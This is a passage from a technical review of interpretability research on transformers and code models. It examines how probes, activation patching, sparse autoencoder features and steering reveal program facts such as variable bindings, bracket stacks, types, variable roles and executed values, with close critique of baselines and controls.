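A further problem is that the prompts included the final grids, which had been produced under the original meanings, so the activations could contain clues specific to those meanings. When Jin and Rinard replaced the final grids with empty ones, the advantage over the flipped meanings shrank to 0.7 points or less, while the advantage over the adversarial meanings remained between 4.1 and 15.1 points. However, the adversarial meanings replace the two marker operations, which never moved the robot, with turns, so the new states may simply be harder to compute.

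Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, raised both problems themselves and ran a stricter test. They used random programs, replaced the final grid with the starting one, and permuted the meanings of only the three movement operations. For states after six to ten operations, probes with hidden layers did about 12 to 15 points better on the original meanings than on the permuted ones. For shorter and longer runs, whose end states the model had never seen in training, the advantage was about 4 to 7 points, so recall of the training text is unlikely to explain all of it. Swapping only left and right made no difference, which they attribute to the similarity of mirrored paths.

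None of these experiments edits the model's activations, so they cannot show whether the model uses the robot's state to write programs. Rinard acknowledges in MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve* that the experiments were "not designed to answer" that question.

Editing the state that a probe reads can test whether the model uses that state. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) did this with a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. After an edit to one square, the model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the edited board, even when that board could not occur in real play. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) made similar edits in transformers trained to solve a puzzle cube. The edits redirected the models' moves more often when the models had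 also been trained to predict the cube's state.

### Following a chain of assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, made interventions central to their study. Their programs have 16 lines that assign a digit or another variable to a variable, and a 17th line that asks for one variable's value. Here is a shortened example:

```
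1  k = 3
2  m = k
3  b = 8
4  q = b
5  p = m
6  z = q
7  #z:
```

The answer is 8, because `z` gets its value from `q`, `q` gets it from `b`, and `b` is 8. This chain has three steps. Chains in the data have one to four steps, and other chains act as distractors. A textbook interpreter would go through the lines in order and keep a table of every variable's value.

The researchers trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters, 12 layers and eight attention heads per layer on 450,000 programs. Its accuracy rose in jumps:

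| Stage | Accuracy | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| First 800 training steps | about 12% | Answered with a digit, but rarely the right one |
| Steps 1,200 to 14,000 | about 56% | Often gave the number on line 1 or line 2 |
| End of training | over 99.9% | Followed chains in most programs |

The shortcut in the middle stage works because the program generator was more likely to extend long chains than short ones, and long chains usually begin near the top. In the example, the shortcut would give 3. Training runs from six random starting points all went through the same three stages.

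To trace the finished model's mechanism, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the queried chain, for example from 8 to 5. They then patched activations from the changed program into the original run, one layer and token at a time. A patch succeeded if the model answered 5.

When the answer came after line 2, the locations where patching worked moved along the chain. In the example, the number's information would start at the `8` on line 3, pass to the `b` on line 4, the `q` on line 6 and the `z` in the query, and finally reach the colon, where the model gives its answer. Patching single heads showed which ones moved it. Head 5 in layer 6 (6.5) was the most important for the first step, with a smaller contribution from 7.7. Heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 handled the later steps, and 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 brought the number to the colon. Head 8.3 took part in two steps, which suggests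 that the model represents the number similarly along the chain. The explanation is less complete for four-step chains, where the signal disappeared partway.

The researchers also used classifiers to find the directions that carried this information, selecting 10 components of the residual stream that predicted the number on a line and 26 that predicted the variable's name. Swapping only those components between programs had the intended effect in 92.17 per cent of cases for numbers and 87.08 per cent for names, which shows that the model used the information the classifiers recovered.

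The interpreter's full table of values was not recoverable in the same way. Linear probes at the end of each line predicted the complete table in at most 8.90 per cent of cases, and the value of an assigned variable in at most 30.87 per cent. The 8.90 per cent may overstate how well the probes recover full tables, because one in sixteen of these tables comes after the first line and contains only one assigned variable. A non-linear probe, or one at other tokens, might do better, but the model does not need the whole table to answer a question about one variable.

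### The shortcut that survived

The final model still used the line-1 shortcut. When the answer was on line 1 and the chain had two or more steps, the number went straight to the colon in the first layers without passing along the chain. Throughout training, patching the colon at layer 2 changed the model's answer in over 80 per cent of programs with the answer on line 1. The line-2 shortcut faded after the early stages. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model built its chain-following mechanism on top of the line-1 shortcut and overrode it only when the shortcut would fail.

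The model therefore used two procedures to reach an accuracy above 99.9 per cent, and neither matches the textbook interpreter. The difference between them appeared when the researchers tested programs with 2 to 25 lines, which included unfamiliar lengths. The model stayed accurate across these lengths when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when it was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs with fewer than 14 lines or more than 17. The model also followed chains of up to 13 steps when the answer was not near the top.

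This fits a broader result from *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), which extracted simple programs from trained transformers. It found that transformers that generalise to longer inputs on algorithmic tasks often implement a readable program in RASP, the language that Tracr compiles. Failure on longer inputs is therefore a useful warning that a model may be relying on something other than such a program.

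Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, offer an explanation of why surface patterns come first. Training adjusts an attention head's score for a token in proportion to the attention the token already receives. If a head attends almost entirely to a punctuation mark, the weight on the relevant variable is roughly

A_variable ≈ exp(−(s_punctuation − s_variable)),

where s is the score before the weights are normalised. With a gap of 5, the weight is about 0.007, so the head has little chance to learn that the variable matters. In a small transformer trained on synthetic code, the gradients for variable tokens did stay low at first and then surge. The shortcut in the assignment programs depends on line position, not punctuation, so the same explanation may not apply there.

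The training data can discourage such shortcuts. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences that assign numbers to variables and then add two numbers or variables modulo 59. They inserted random padding so that the model could not infer the answer from a variable's absolute position. They held out about 30 per cent of the possible number pairs from training, and the model answered 99.4 per cent of a test set of held-out pairs correctly.

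The mechanism Exoo and colleagues found is cleaner than the one in the assignment programs. Attention looks up the numbers assigned to the variables, and the last MLP adds them, as it does when the numbers appear directly in the sum. Probes could predict the model's answer only after this MLP. When they isolated the addition circuit and gave it every pair of numbers, it was right 99.94 per cent of the time. However, the task is simpler and the detailed analysis covers one training run, so the padding may not be the main reason for the difference.

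### Matching brackets

A parser has to match every closing bracket with the right opening one, usually by keeping the open brackets on a stack. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) isolated this task by training two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on balanced sequences. At first, the sequences had 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep.

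They looked for three facts: the depth, which is the number of brackets currently open; the stack top, which is the most recent bracket still open; and the distance between two brackets in the syntax tree. In `([{}])`, the depth after the third bracket is 3 and the stack top is `{`, so the next closing bracket has to be `}`. The models predicted the correct type for 98.2 to 100 per cent of closing brackets that came at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket.

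A probe read the stack top perfectly, and the second layer's attention head put about 98 per cent or more of its weight on it. Depth was harder to read. In the base model, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth and explained 44 per cent of its variation. For distance, the correlation was only 0.35, and the predictions were less accurate than always guessing the average. Sharma and colleagues describe all three facts as decodable, which overstates the result for distance.

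They then intervened on each fact:

- Blocking the second layer's attention to the stack top lowered accuracy by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking attention to a random position.
- Removing the depth probe's directions from the residual stream caused no drop in four harder versions of the task, where the probe explained 71 to 89 per cent of the variation in depth.
- Removing the two main directions of the distance probe also caused no drop, while removing two random directions cost 19.7 points. With 16 directions, the losses were 31.6 and 62.5 points.

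The attention result is clear, and patching supports it. Restoring the correct activation before the second layer's attention had no effect, while restoring it afterward fully repaired the answer. The full repair was inevitable, because only the patched position's vector affects the answer after that point, so the informative result is the lack of repair beforehand.

The evidence that the model does not use depth and distance is weaker, because the accuracy measure only covers which type of bracket closes, and that depends only on the stack top. Depth matters for another prediction, since at maximum depth the next bracket must be a closing one. The team also removed eight probe directions from the vectors that the second layer uses to compute its attention weights, and attention to the stack top fell by 0.78. They conclude that attention probably uses this information to find the right bracket,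 although showing that the effect is specific to these directions would require a comparison with random ones.

A network from another training run reached similar accuracy but matched brackets in the first layer. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) found that typical attention patterns in two-layer transformers trained on brackets do not exactly match the expected stack-like pattern, and proved that other patterns can solve the task. A method that reports no stack-like attention may therefore be correct for one network and wrong for another trained on the same language.

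### When a recoverable fact proved to be used

| Study | Program fact | What the probe found | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Rinard | Robot's position, direction and obstacle | 63–82% accuracy | None on the activations | Use unknown |
| Wu and colleagues | Number reached by a chain | 10 predictive components | Swap those components | 92% success |
| Wu and colleagues | Variable name | 26 predictive components | Swap those components | 87% success |
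| Sharma and colleagues | Stack top | 100% accuracy | Block attention to it | Accuracy falls 96.7 points |
| Sharma and colleagues | Depth | Explains 71–89% of variation in harder tasks | Remove the probe's directions | No drop |

The facts that the models were shown to use were ones the answer directly required, such as the number at the end of a chain or the bracket waiting to be closed. High probe accuracy did not distinguish these facts from depth, because probes could also read depth well in the harder tasks.

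Some of these interventions support stronger conclusions than others. Each swap in the assignment programs should produce a particular new answer, so when it does, this shows that the swapped components carry the number or name itself. Blocking attention to a position shows only that the model needs something from that position. Finding that removing directions has no effect is weaker evidence still, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

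A model can also use a fact on some inputs and ignore it on others. In the assignment model, the intermediate steps of a chain matter when the answer is on a later line, but the shortcut mostly bypasses them when the answer is on line 1. A method that reported no chain-following would look correct on a benchmark containing only programs with answers on line 1, and a benchmark without those programs could not test whether a method detects the shortcut.

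## Probes for types, scope, data flow and variable roles

Pretrained language models learn from large collections of real code and text that nobody designed around a particular program fact. Static analysis can still label any code they read, and researchers have used such labels to train probes for scope, data flow, types and variable roles. Most of this work only observes activations, so it shows which facts can be recovered from them but seldom shows which facts the models use.

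### Scope and the choice of baseline

Troshin and Chirkova (2022), in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, tested whether scope is recoverable from models that read Java. They took functions that declare a variable, inserted a statement that prints it somewhere further down, and trained a linear probe to tell whether the variable was still in scope there. These two lines contain the same tokens, but Java accepts only the first:

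```
if (a > 0) { int b = a; System.out.println(b); }
if (a > 0) { int b = a; } System.out.println(b);
```

The scope probe was wrong in 1.4 per cent of cases with CodeT5 and 4.2 per cent with PLBART. However, Karmakar and Robbes (2023) note in *INSPECT* that always answering "in scope" is right 90 per cent of the time on this test. The probes made 86 and 58 per cent fewer errors than this baseline, respectively.

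Troshin and Chirkova also hid parts of the code to see what the probes depended on. Hiding punctuation raised the error on almost every task, while hiding keywords made little difference and replacing names with neutral ones mattered mainly for a task about names. The punctuation result is ambiguous for scope. Braces determine scope in Java, so a model that tracks scope correctly needs them, but so does a crude rule that calls a variable out of scope whenever a closing brace stands between its declaration and its use. This rule catches nearly every out-of-scope use and goes wrong only when another block opens and closes in between, so a test would need many such blocks to distinguish the rule from correct scope tracking.

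Karmakar and Robbes used a different baseline, BERT, which had trained on English books and Wikipedia but never on code. They compared eight code models with it on 15 tasks, each with 10,000 Java methods. Three of the eight did worse overall than BERT. The code models were clearly better at telling kinds of identifiers and keywords apart. On counting the distinct variables in a method, most did worse than BERT, and the best was right for about a third of methods, with ten possible answers. A probe on a code model can therefore beat chance for reasons unrelated to the model's training on code.

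Plots of activations can mislead in a similar way. To show how a transformer binds variables, Zhao and Du plotted the activations at positions where programs mention a variable, and found a separate cluster for each variable. But they had first trained a probe to predict the variable's identity and kept only the 30 dimensions that mattered most to the probe, which favours separate clusters. The variable's name is also the token at that position, so the vectors that enter the first layer would probably form clusters too. The plot therefore does not show that the model has linked a use of the variable to its declaration.

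### Syntax, data flow and control flow

*Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared how well probes could recover the syntax tree, data dependence, control dependence and control flow from seven models. One statement is control-dependent on another if the other determines whether it runs. In `total`, line 7 is control-dependent on the comparison in line 6. For each structure, the probe used the activations for two pieces of code to predict whether those pieces were connected.

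Ma and colleagues scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses. Scores for syntax were above 0.7 in several layers and models, and those for control and data dependence were above 0.6 in CodeBERT, an early code model. Control flow had the lowest scores, a result they link to language models' trouble predicting how code executes.

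This ranking may partly reflect surface cues. The nesting of statements reveals much of a program's control dependence, while a control-flow edge may lead back to a distant line. The probe was also a small network with its own attention layer, so without a control task it is hard to tell how much of each structure the probe computed itself.

For data flow, Troshin and Chirkova's linear probe predicted whether two tokens were unconnected, one took its value from the other, or one was computed from the other. It was wrong about 16 per cent of the time for CodeT5. GraphCodeBERT did best, but its training had included predicting data-flow connections, so its result is weak evidence of what a model learns from code alone. A probe with hidden layers did much better than the linear one on this task and about the same on the others.

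Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, also found that data flow is not linearly encoded, using a method that trains no classifier. The method groups activations into clusters that each hold a single label, then checks which cluster each new example falls into. If a linear boundary were enough to separate the labels, there would be one cluster per label. Most models had more, often about twice as many clusters as labels.

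The method also produced many false positives, which average accuracy would hide. In the last layers of eight models, it recognised 84 to 94 per cent of real data-flow connections, but reported connections for 29 to 43 per cent of unconnected pairs.

Anand and colleagues conclude that code models fail to encode relations between identifiers and syntactic tokens such as `if`. Part of their evidence is that the clusters poorly predicted how far apart a keyword and an identifier were in the syntax tree. For CodeT5, accuracy fell from 78 per cent for pairs two steps apart to 48 per cent for those six steps apart. This evidence is too weak for the conclusion, because a model can encode a relation in a form that one method misses. Wu and colleagues found such a case in their assignment programs, where they used patching to trace values that linear probes mostly failed to decode.

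### Declared types in three languages

*Beyond Syntax* (North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo, 2025) tests whether models represent a variable's type in the same way in Python, Java and Go. The abstract also mentions function scope, but the experiments cover only types, and the paper leaves scope to future work. Llama 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B each had attention heads that, at a variable's name, always attended most to the token that declares its type, whichever of the three languages the code was in.

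They then trained probes with one hidden layer to predict the type from the residual stream at the variable's name. Probes trained on one language were 72 to 100 per cent accurate on the others. They set the outputs of the heads they had found to zero and applied the same probes again. The table shows each probe's accuracy on the language it was trained on, before and after the heads were zeroed.

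| Model | Python | Java | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% → 55% | 100% → 85% | 100% → 40% |
| GPT-J 6B | 100% → 30% | 100% → 95% | 100% → 85% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 100% → 44% | 100% → 98% | 100% → 91% |

North and colleagues suggest that the Java and Go probes could fall back on cues specific to those languages, and that the models might even convert other languages into a Python-like form. The Go result for Llama 2 does not fit this pattern.

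They also say that the ablation removed type information from the variable names. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the probes were trained on intact activations and may fail on altered ones that still contain the type. Retraining the probes on the ablated activations would test whether the type is still there, and ablating the same number of other heads would show whether the effect is specific to these heads. The types were also written in the code, so the heads may only have copied them.

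### A call that only types can resolve

Gorgone and Carcassi designed a harder test, in which a model has to complete a function call by matching types. The following example resembles their untyped Python programs, with a question mark for the gap:

```
def f_a(v):
    return v - 1
def f_b(w):
    return len(w)
n = 6
y = f_?(n)
```

The answer is `f_a`, because `n` is an integer and `len` does not accept integers. The data uses eight types: strings, Booleans, integers, floating-point numbers and lists of each. The two functions in a program always take different types, and the names and literal values are random, so neither reveals the answer.

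The models were SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) and CodeLlama (7 billion parameters), both from 2023. Both can fill a gap using the code on either side. Gorgone and Carcassi trained linear probes on every layer, at the position where the model is about to fill the gap. They trained the probes to predict the type of the argument `n`, the type of the result `y`, and which of the two functions belongs in the gap.

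The control task gave each token a new random label, and the control probes scored close to chance. Selectivity is therefore roughly accuracy minus a constant, 12.5 points for the eight types and 50 for the two functions. High selectivity with this control does not rule out that the probes rely on surface cues. The table gives the highest selectivity for probes trained and tested on the same kind of code, with CodeLlama before the slash and SantaCoder after it.

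| Task | Maximum if the control is at chance | Java | Annotated Python | Untyped Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument type | 87.5 | 87 / 87 | 86 / 86 | 84 / 85 |
| Result type | 87.5 | 91 / 83 | 83 / 79 | 44 / 40 |
| Choice of function | 50 | 50 / 47 | 47 / 43 | 12 / 4 |

One score, 91, is above the maximum, so the control probe in that case must have scored below chance.

In untyped Python, the probes identified the argument's type about 97 per cent of the time, but they identified the right function only about 62 per cent of the time for CodeLlama and 54 per cent for SantaCoder. The line `n = 6` shows that `n` is an integer, so to find the type a model only has to connect the name with the value next to it. Choosing the function takes more work because the model must also work out from each function's body which types it accepts. In Java and annotated Python, the function headers state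 those types, and the probes found the right function almost every time.

In the typed programs, the result type is declared just before the gap. A Java version of the last line would begin `int y = f_`, so a high score does not show that the model inferred what the function returns. Untyped Python has no such declaration, and accuracy falls to about 57 and 53 per cent. A probe that could read both functions' return types but had to guess between them would be right about 56 per cent of the time, if the two types were independent and equally likely to be any of the eight. The Python scores are therefore weak evidence that the models had worked out which function the call needed.

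The probes may have failed to recover the right function because the models don't encode it or because the probes can't find it. Comparing the probes' choices with the functions the models actually chose would help separate these explanations, because a model that usually chooses the right function must encode it in some form. The probes trained on untyped Python also performed better on Java, with selectivities of 29 and 16, than on untyped Python. They had evidently found a direction related to the choice, but its signal is stronger when the code includes explicit types.

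Probes for argument types transferred better between languages. When trained on untyped Python and tested on Java, they reached a selectivity of 47 for CodeLlama and 73 for SantaCoder. When trained on Java and tested on untyped Python, they reached 73 and 64, respectively. Since untyped Python has no annotations to copy, this is good evidence that the models represent types in partly the same way in both languages. It does not show that the models use these representations to write code, but experiments that steer type predictions can test this.

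### Misleading variable names

Gorgone and Carcassi then gave every variable and function a name that contradicted its type, such as `var_str` for an integer, and tested the existing probes without retraining them. For argument types in untyped Python, selectivity fell from 84 to 61 in CodeLlama and from 85 to 76 in SantaCoder. It also fell when the code stated the types. In Java, it fell from 87 to 74 in CodeLlama and to 71 in SantaCoder. In annotated Python, it fell from 86 to 64 in CodeLlama and to 70 in SantaCoder.

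The names in the training data were random, so the probes could not have learned to read types from names, which is the usual explanation for such a fall in accuracy. More likely, the word "str" in a name moves the model's activations towards the ones it has for strings. But a name of this form is also unlike the random names the probes were trained on, and that alone could lower accuracy. Testing names such as `var_blue` would show how much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity.

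The errors were systematic. The probe on SantaCoder's activations mistook integers for floating-point numbers, and the one on CodeLlama's made the opposite mistake. The probes classified strings fairly consistently. They often recognised a list but mistook the type of its elements, so a single accuracy figure for types doesn't show which distinctions the probes can recover.

### Labelling what variables do

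Variables of the same type can serve different purposes. In `total`, `n` and `s` are both integers that grow in a loop, but `n` grows by a fixed amount and `s` by an amount that depends on the data. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev et al., 2026) studies such differences using eleven roles that Jorma Sajaniemi defined for the psychology of programming. In these terms, `n` is a stepper, `s` a gatherer, `x` a walker and `cap` a fixed value.

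One study used rules to find variable roles in a code property graph, which combines a program's syntax, control flow and data dependence. For a "most-wanted holder", which keeps the best value so far, the rule matches a comparison between a candidate and the current value, followed by a conditional replacement. Across 126,926 files in C, C++, JavaScript, Python and Ruby, the rules assigned at least one role to about 1.74 million of the 3.53 million variables.

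A person also labeled 660 variables without seeing the automatic labels. In the table, precision is the share of automatic labels that the person agreed with, and recall is the share of the person's labels that the rules found.

| Role | Behaviour | Variables | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | Keeps its initial value | 1,299,987 | 83% | 61% |
| Temporary | Holds a value briefly | 254,441 | 83% | 59% |
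| Container | Stores elements that the program adds or removes | 88,712 | 73% | 82% |
| Walker | Moves through a data structure | 41,686 | 100% | 79% |
| Stepper | Follows a predictable sequence | 37,006 | 96% | 58% |
| Most-recent holder | Keeps the latest value | 10,834 | 67% | 47% |
| One-way flag | Changes between two values at most once | 7,197 | 100% | 81% |
| Gatherer | Accumulates values | 4,794 | 90% | 72% |
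| Most-wanted holder | Keeps the best value so far | 1,499 | 91% | 100% |
| Organizer | Only reorders its elements | 747 | 85% | 90% |
| Follower | Takes on another variable's values | 724 | 90% | 82% |

These figures show that the rules miss many roles, but they do not apply to the whole corpus, because the sample deliberately included variables whose names suggested a role the rules had not assigned.

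### Good rankings and wrong verdicts

Vasson and colleagues trained linear probes on four layers of each of five models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. They paired each variable that had a role with one that lacked that role, in the same language and with similar surface features. The test set had 4,238 pairs.

The probes' area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one, averaged between 0.906 and 0.913 across the five models. Little of this performance depended on variable names. When the researchers gave the variables neutral names in 100 pairs per role, AUROC fell by at most 1.7 points, to between 0.878 and 0.887. A classifier that used only the name fell from 0.602 to 0.492, about chance. The researchers left other identifiers and comments unchanged, so the probes may have used cues from those.

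A stricter test changes a variable's role but leaves most of the code unchanged. For example, changing line 7 of `total` from `s = s + x` to `s = x` turns `s` from a gatherer into a most-recent holder. The researchers used language models to review such edits and kept 1,698 pairs. The probes scored the original above the edited version in 81 to 88 per cent of pairs. A classifier given only the text of the code did so in 75 per cent, so the activations added some information, though less than the comparison with chance suggests.

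When the probes had to give a yes-or-no answer, they still assigned the old role to 68 to 71 per cent of the edited variables. This is consistent with their good rankings, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a probe labels any variable that scores above 0 a "gatherer", and it scores the original `s` at 2.0, the edited `s` at 0.8 and an unrelated variable at −1.5. It ranks all three correctly, but it still labels the edited `s` a gatherer because 0.8 is above 0.

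The threshold came from the matched pairs, in which the variables without the role were taken from other code. An edited variable keeps its loop, starting value and neighbours, so it is a much harder negative example. The probe's score seems to combine evidence about the role with evidence about the kind of code in which the role usually occurs. That is enough to rank variables, but a researcher who used the probe to label code would report many roles that are not there. Moving the threshold to reduce these false positives would make the probe miss more real roles.

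The models did less well than the probes when Vasson and colleagues prompted them directly. With eight worked examples in the prompt, Gemma 3 12B classified about 66 per cent of variables correctly in a balanced set, and Gemma 3 27B classified 72 per cent. The probes' yes-or-no predictions had a balanced accuracy of 83 per cent on a different set. The models may encode information that they do not use in their answers, or the probes may have learned the labelling rules better from thousands of training pairs than the models could from eight examples.

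### Where the probe reads

In `s = s + x`, the first `s` comes before the expression that makes the variable a gatherer. These models process tokens from left to right, so the vector at that `s` cannot contain information from the rest of the line. The researchers therefore inserted another mention of the variable after the statement, such as `print(s)`, and read the activations there, so that the activations could reflect the whole statement. They also trained separate probes for two other positions, using one layer of each model.

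| Position | Edited pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| The variable in the original statement | 50–59% |
| The end of the statement | 79–92% |
| The inserted mention | 86–92% |

A researcher who probed only the variable might conclude that the models do not represent roles, when the architecture actually prevents them from using the relevant text at that position. The inserted mention changes the program and could prompt the model to retrieve information about the variable. The result at the end of the statement largely addresses this concern because it was obtained without changing the code.

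Results also depended on the language. Overall AUROC was about 0.91, but for steppers it averaged 0.97 in Python and only 0.68 in JavaScript.

### Sparse features and their names

Vasson and colleagues used the same labels to compare ordinary activations with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation and on 64 SAE features, and also tested the best single feature. The ranges cover the five models.

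| Input to the classifier | AUROC on matched pairs | Edited pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 0.91 | 81–88% |
| SAE reconstruction | 0.86–0.88 | 74–78% |
| 64 SAE features | 0.85–0.88 | 72–75% |
| One SAE feature | 0.72–0.78 | 62–71% |

Using 64 features instead of one recovered much of the lost performance, so the SAEs spread information about a role over many features. But on the edited pairs, even 64 features did no better than the text-only classifier, which scored 75 per cent.

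Single features show how a plausible name can mislead. These three come from Gemma 3 4B, with descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features:

| Role the feature predicts | Description | AUROC on matched pairs | AUROC on edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way flag | "boolean data types" | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Most-wanted holder | "highest or lowest extremes" | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Stepper | "loop variables and iterators" | 0.76 | 0.54 |

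The first feature separates one-way flags from other variables almost perfectly in ordinary code, because a flag is usually a Boolean. But an edit can stop a variable from being a one-way flag while leaving it a Boolean. On the edited pairs, the feature's AUROC is well below 0.5, so the edited versions tended to score higher than the originals. Someone who tested the feature only on ordinary code could easily have named it "one-way flag".

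### Steering towards and away from a role

Vasson and colleagues steered the three Gemma models while the models solved short Python problems, to test whether these features affect what a model writes. They induced a role by adding a feature's direction to the residual stream at every generated token, and suppressed one by changing the model's weights so that no component could write along that direction. They then ran the role labeller and the problem's tests on the new program.

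The tests matter because a broken program can lose a role for trivial reasons. These are the results for suppression, in cases where the model had originally used the role:

| Model | Role disappeared | Role disappeared and the new program passed | Role disappeared and both programs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41 of 91 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72 of 109 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 131 of 187 | 15 | 13 |

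Random SAE features from the same layer served as controls. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing the feature for most-wanted holders removed the role from every eligible program, but so did suppressing at least one of the random features. Across all features, suppressing the chosen ones changed the role while keeping the program working 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points more often than suppressing random ones. For induction, the difference was 0.9 to 1.9 points. All six confidence intervals included zero.

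Induction was weak even without the requirement to pass the tests. For the five most closely examined features in Gemma 2 2B, induction produced the intended role in 10 to 19 per cent of eligible programs. Some effects on syntax were larger. Adding the stepper feature increased the share of programs that call `range` by 20 points in that model and by 9 in Gemma 3 4B. This fits a feature that promotes loops in general better than one that represents the stepper role.

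In another experiment, the researchers compared probe directions with SAE features at equal strengths, and chose the strength on a separate set of problems so that steering caused no net loss of correct programs. In ten of the eleven combinations of model and role they completed, the best choice was not to steer. In the remaining combination, the probe direction induced the role in three of five programs and the SAE feature in four, but each produced only one program that passed the tests, as did a random direction.

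These results do not rule out that the models use the roles. The unsteered models solved only 33, 14 and 67 of the 121 problems, which left few correct programs to preserve. A direction that predicts a role may also differ from the one the model uses to write it.

### Testing a method with static labels

In the matched pairs, a variable counts as a negative example for a role if the rules did not assign it that role, even if they assigned it another. The human check suggests that the rules miss many steppers, so some variables that a probe seems to mislabel as steppers may in fact be steppers. This problem affects the edited pairs less because a reviewer looked for the role in both versions, but the reviewers were language models, and nobody measured how often they agreed with people.

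Comparisons between methods are more reliable, because every method is tested against the same labels. The comparison between activations and SAE reconstructions is especially useful because an SAE computes its reconstruction from the activation alone, so it cannot add information about a role. On the edited pairs, probes did 4.0 to 12.3 percentage points worse on the reconstructions than on the activations in the five models, and none of the confidence intervals included zero. The SAEs had therefore lost some of the information, or at least made it harder for a linear probe to read. This conclusion does not depend on whether the models use variable roles.

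A method that reports no variable for a fact is harder to judge. If an SAE has no feature for gatherers, the model may not represent that role. If a probe can recover the role from the original activations, the information was available for the SAE to represent. To count the missing feature as an error, a researcher would still need evidence that the model uses that information. For example, the researcher could edit the activations and check that the program changes in the predicted way and still works.

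## Probes for values computed while a program runs

Labels from execution are a stricter test of a probe than types, scopes and variable roles because they change with the input. Examples are the final value of a variable, the answer a call returns and whether the code passes its tests. In `total`, `s` is a gatherer in every call, so a probe can learn to recognise the role from the shape of the loop. But the same code gives `s` a final value of 7 when the limit is 5 and 16 when the limit is 10.

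This advantage disappears if the correct value is also written in the prompt. The call `total([3, 9, 4], 5)` returns 7, which does not appear in the call. With a limit of 4, it returns 3, which does. A probe that finds a 3 in the activations may then have found only the 3 written in the list, which a transformer can copy without comparing or adding anything.

*CodeRL+* (2025), which introduces a method for training models to write code, had models write Python functions, ran them, and trained linear probes to predict the final values of the functions' numerical variables. Each prompt included an example input with its expected output. The final value of the returned variable was often that output, so a probe could do well by reading the answer from the prompt. Examples from the same task also appeared in both the training and test data.

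### Guessing among the values in the prompt

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) uses a baseline that accounts for values visible in the prompt. Each prompt contains eight nouns paired with eight actions, 64 random tokens, and a question about which action belongs to one of the nouns. The actions come from a list of 25, so a random guess from the list is right 4 per cent of the time. But a probe that detects only which actions are in the prompt can guess among those eight and be right 12.5 per cent of the time. This second figure, 1/K for K visible candidates, is the present-set baseline.

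The researchers trained linear probes on 16 models and tested them on questions the models answered wrongly. In the 14 models with enough errors, probe accuracy averaged 19.6 percentage points above the present-set baseline. The researchers also asked about each noun in turn while keeping the pairs the same. Across all 16 models, the probes identified the matching action about half the time on average, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing among the visible actions. The probes were therefore often decoding which action belonged to the noun in the question.

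The result did not extend to prompts in which a later instruction overwrote a pair. Probe accuracy on errors in those prompts was close to the baseline. Programs overwrite values constantly, as line 7 of `total` does whenever it adds to `s`.

### Executed Python

Ravulapalli and Chadha applied the same baseline to real code. They ran the reference solutions to two sets of short Python problems, MBPP and HumanEval, and recorded the final value of a variable in each solution. Four code models predicted these values correctly 70 to 75 per cent of the time. The researchers then tested whether probes could recover the right value when a model's answer was wrong.

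To pass, a probe had to score at least twice the 0.10 chance of guessing correctly among all possible values, a threshold set in advance. Probes on three of the four models passed, scoring 2.8 to 3.7 times chance. But each program contained only about three candidate values, so guessing among those would succeed about 31 per cent of the time.

| | Lowest of the three | Highest of the three |
|---|---|---|
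| Multiple of the 0.10 baseline | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Probe accuracy | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Multiple of the 0.31 baseline | 0.28 / 0.31 = 0.9 | 0.37 / 0.31 = 1.2 |

The probes' accuracy was more than double one baseline but roughly equal to the present-set baseline, which fell within the 95 per cent confidence interval for all four models. The probes named the executed value more often than the most recent one (0.25 against 0.12), so they were not simply repeating the last value. They could still have been using some other cue to choose among the visible values.

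The researchers also gave the models the value the probe had decoded and measured how often this repaired a wrong answer, using a wrong value as a control. In the noun-and-action task, wrong content had lowered accuracy in all 18 runs, but on executed code it repaired some answers in every model. For a DeepSeek model, the repair rate was 0.49 with the decoded value and 0.33 with the wrong one, so much of the repair did not depend on what the probe had found.

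### Tracked objects and predicted outputs

The Boxes task separates initial values from current ones by listing what each box contains and then describing changes to the contents. Probes recovered the initial contents with an accuracy of 0.54 to 0.87 and the current contents with 0.00 to 0.29. Guessing should score above 0.00, but a probe that always named the initial contents would score 0.00 on boxes whose contents had changed. The same probe would have scored fairly well on a benchmark with many unchanged boxes.

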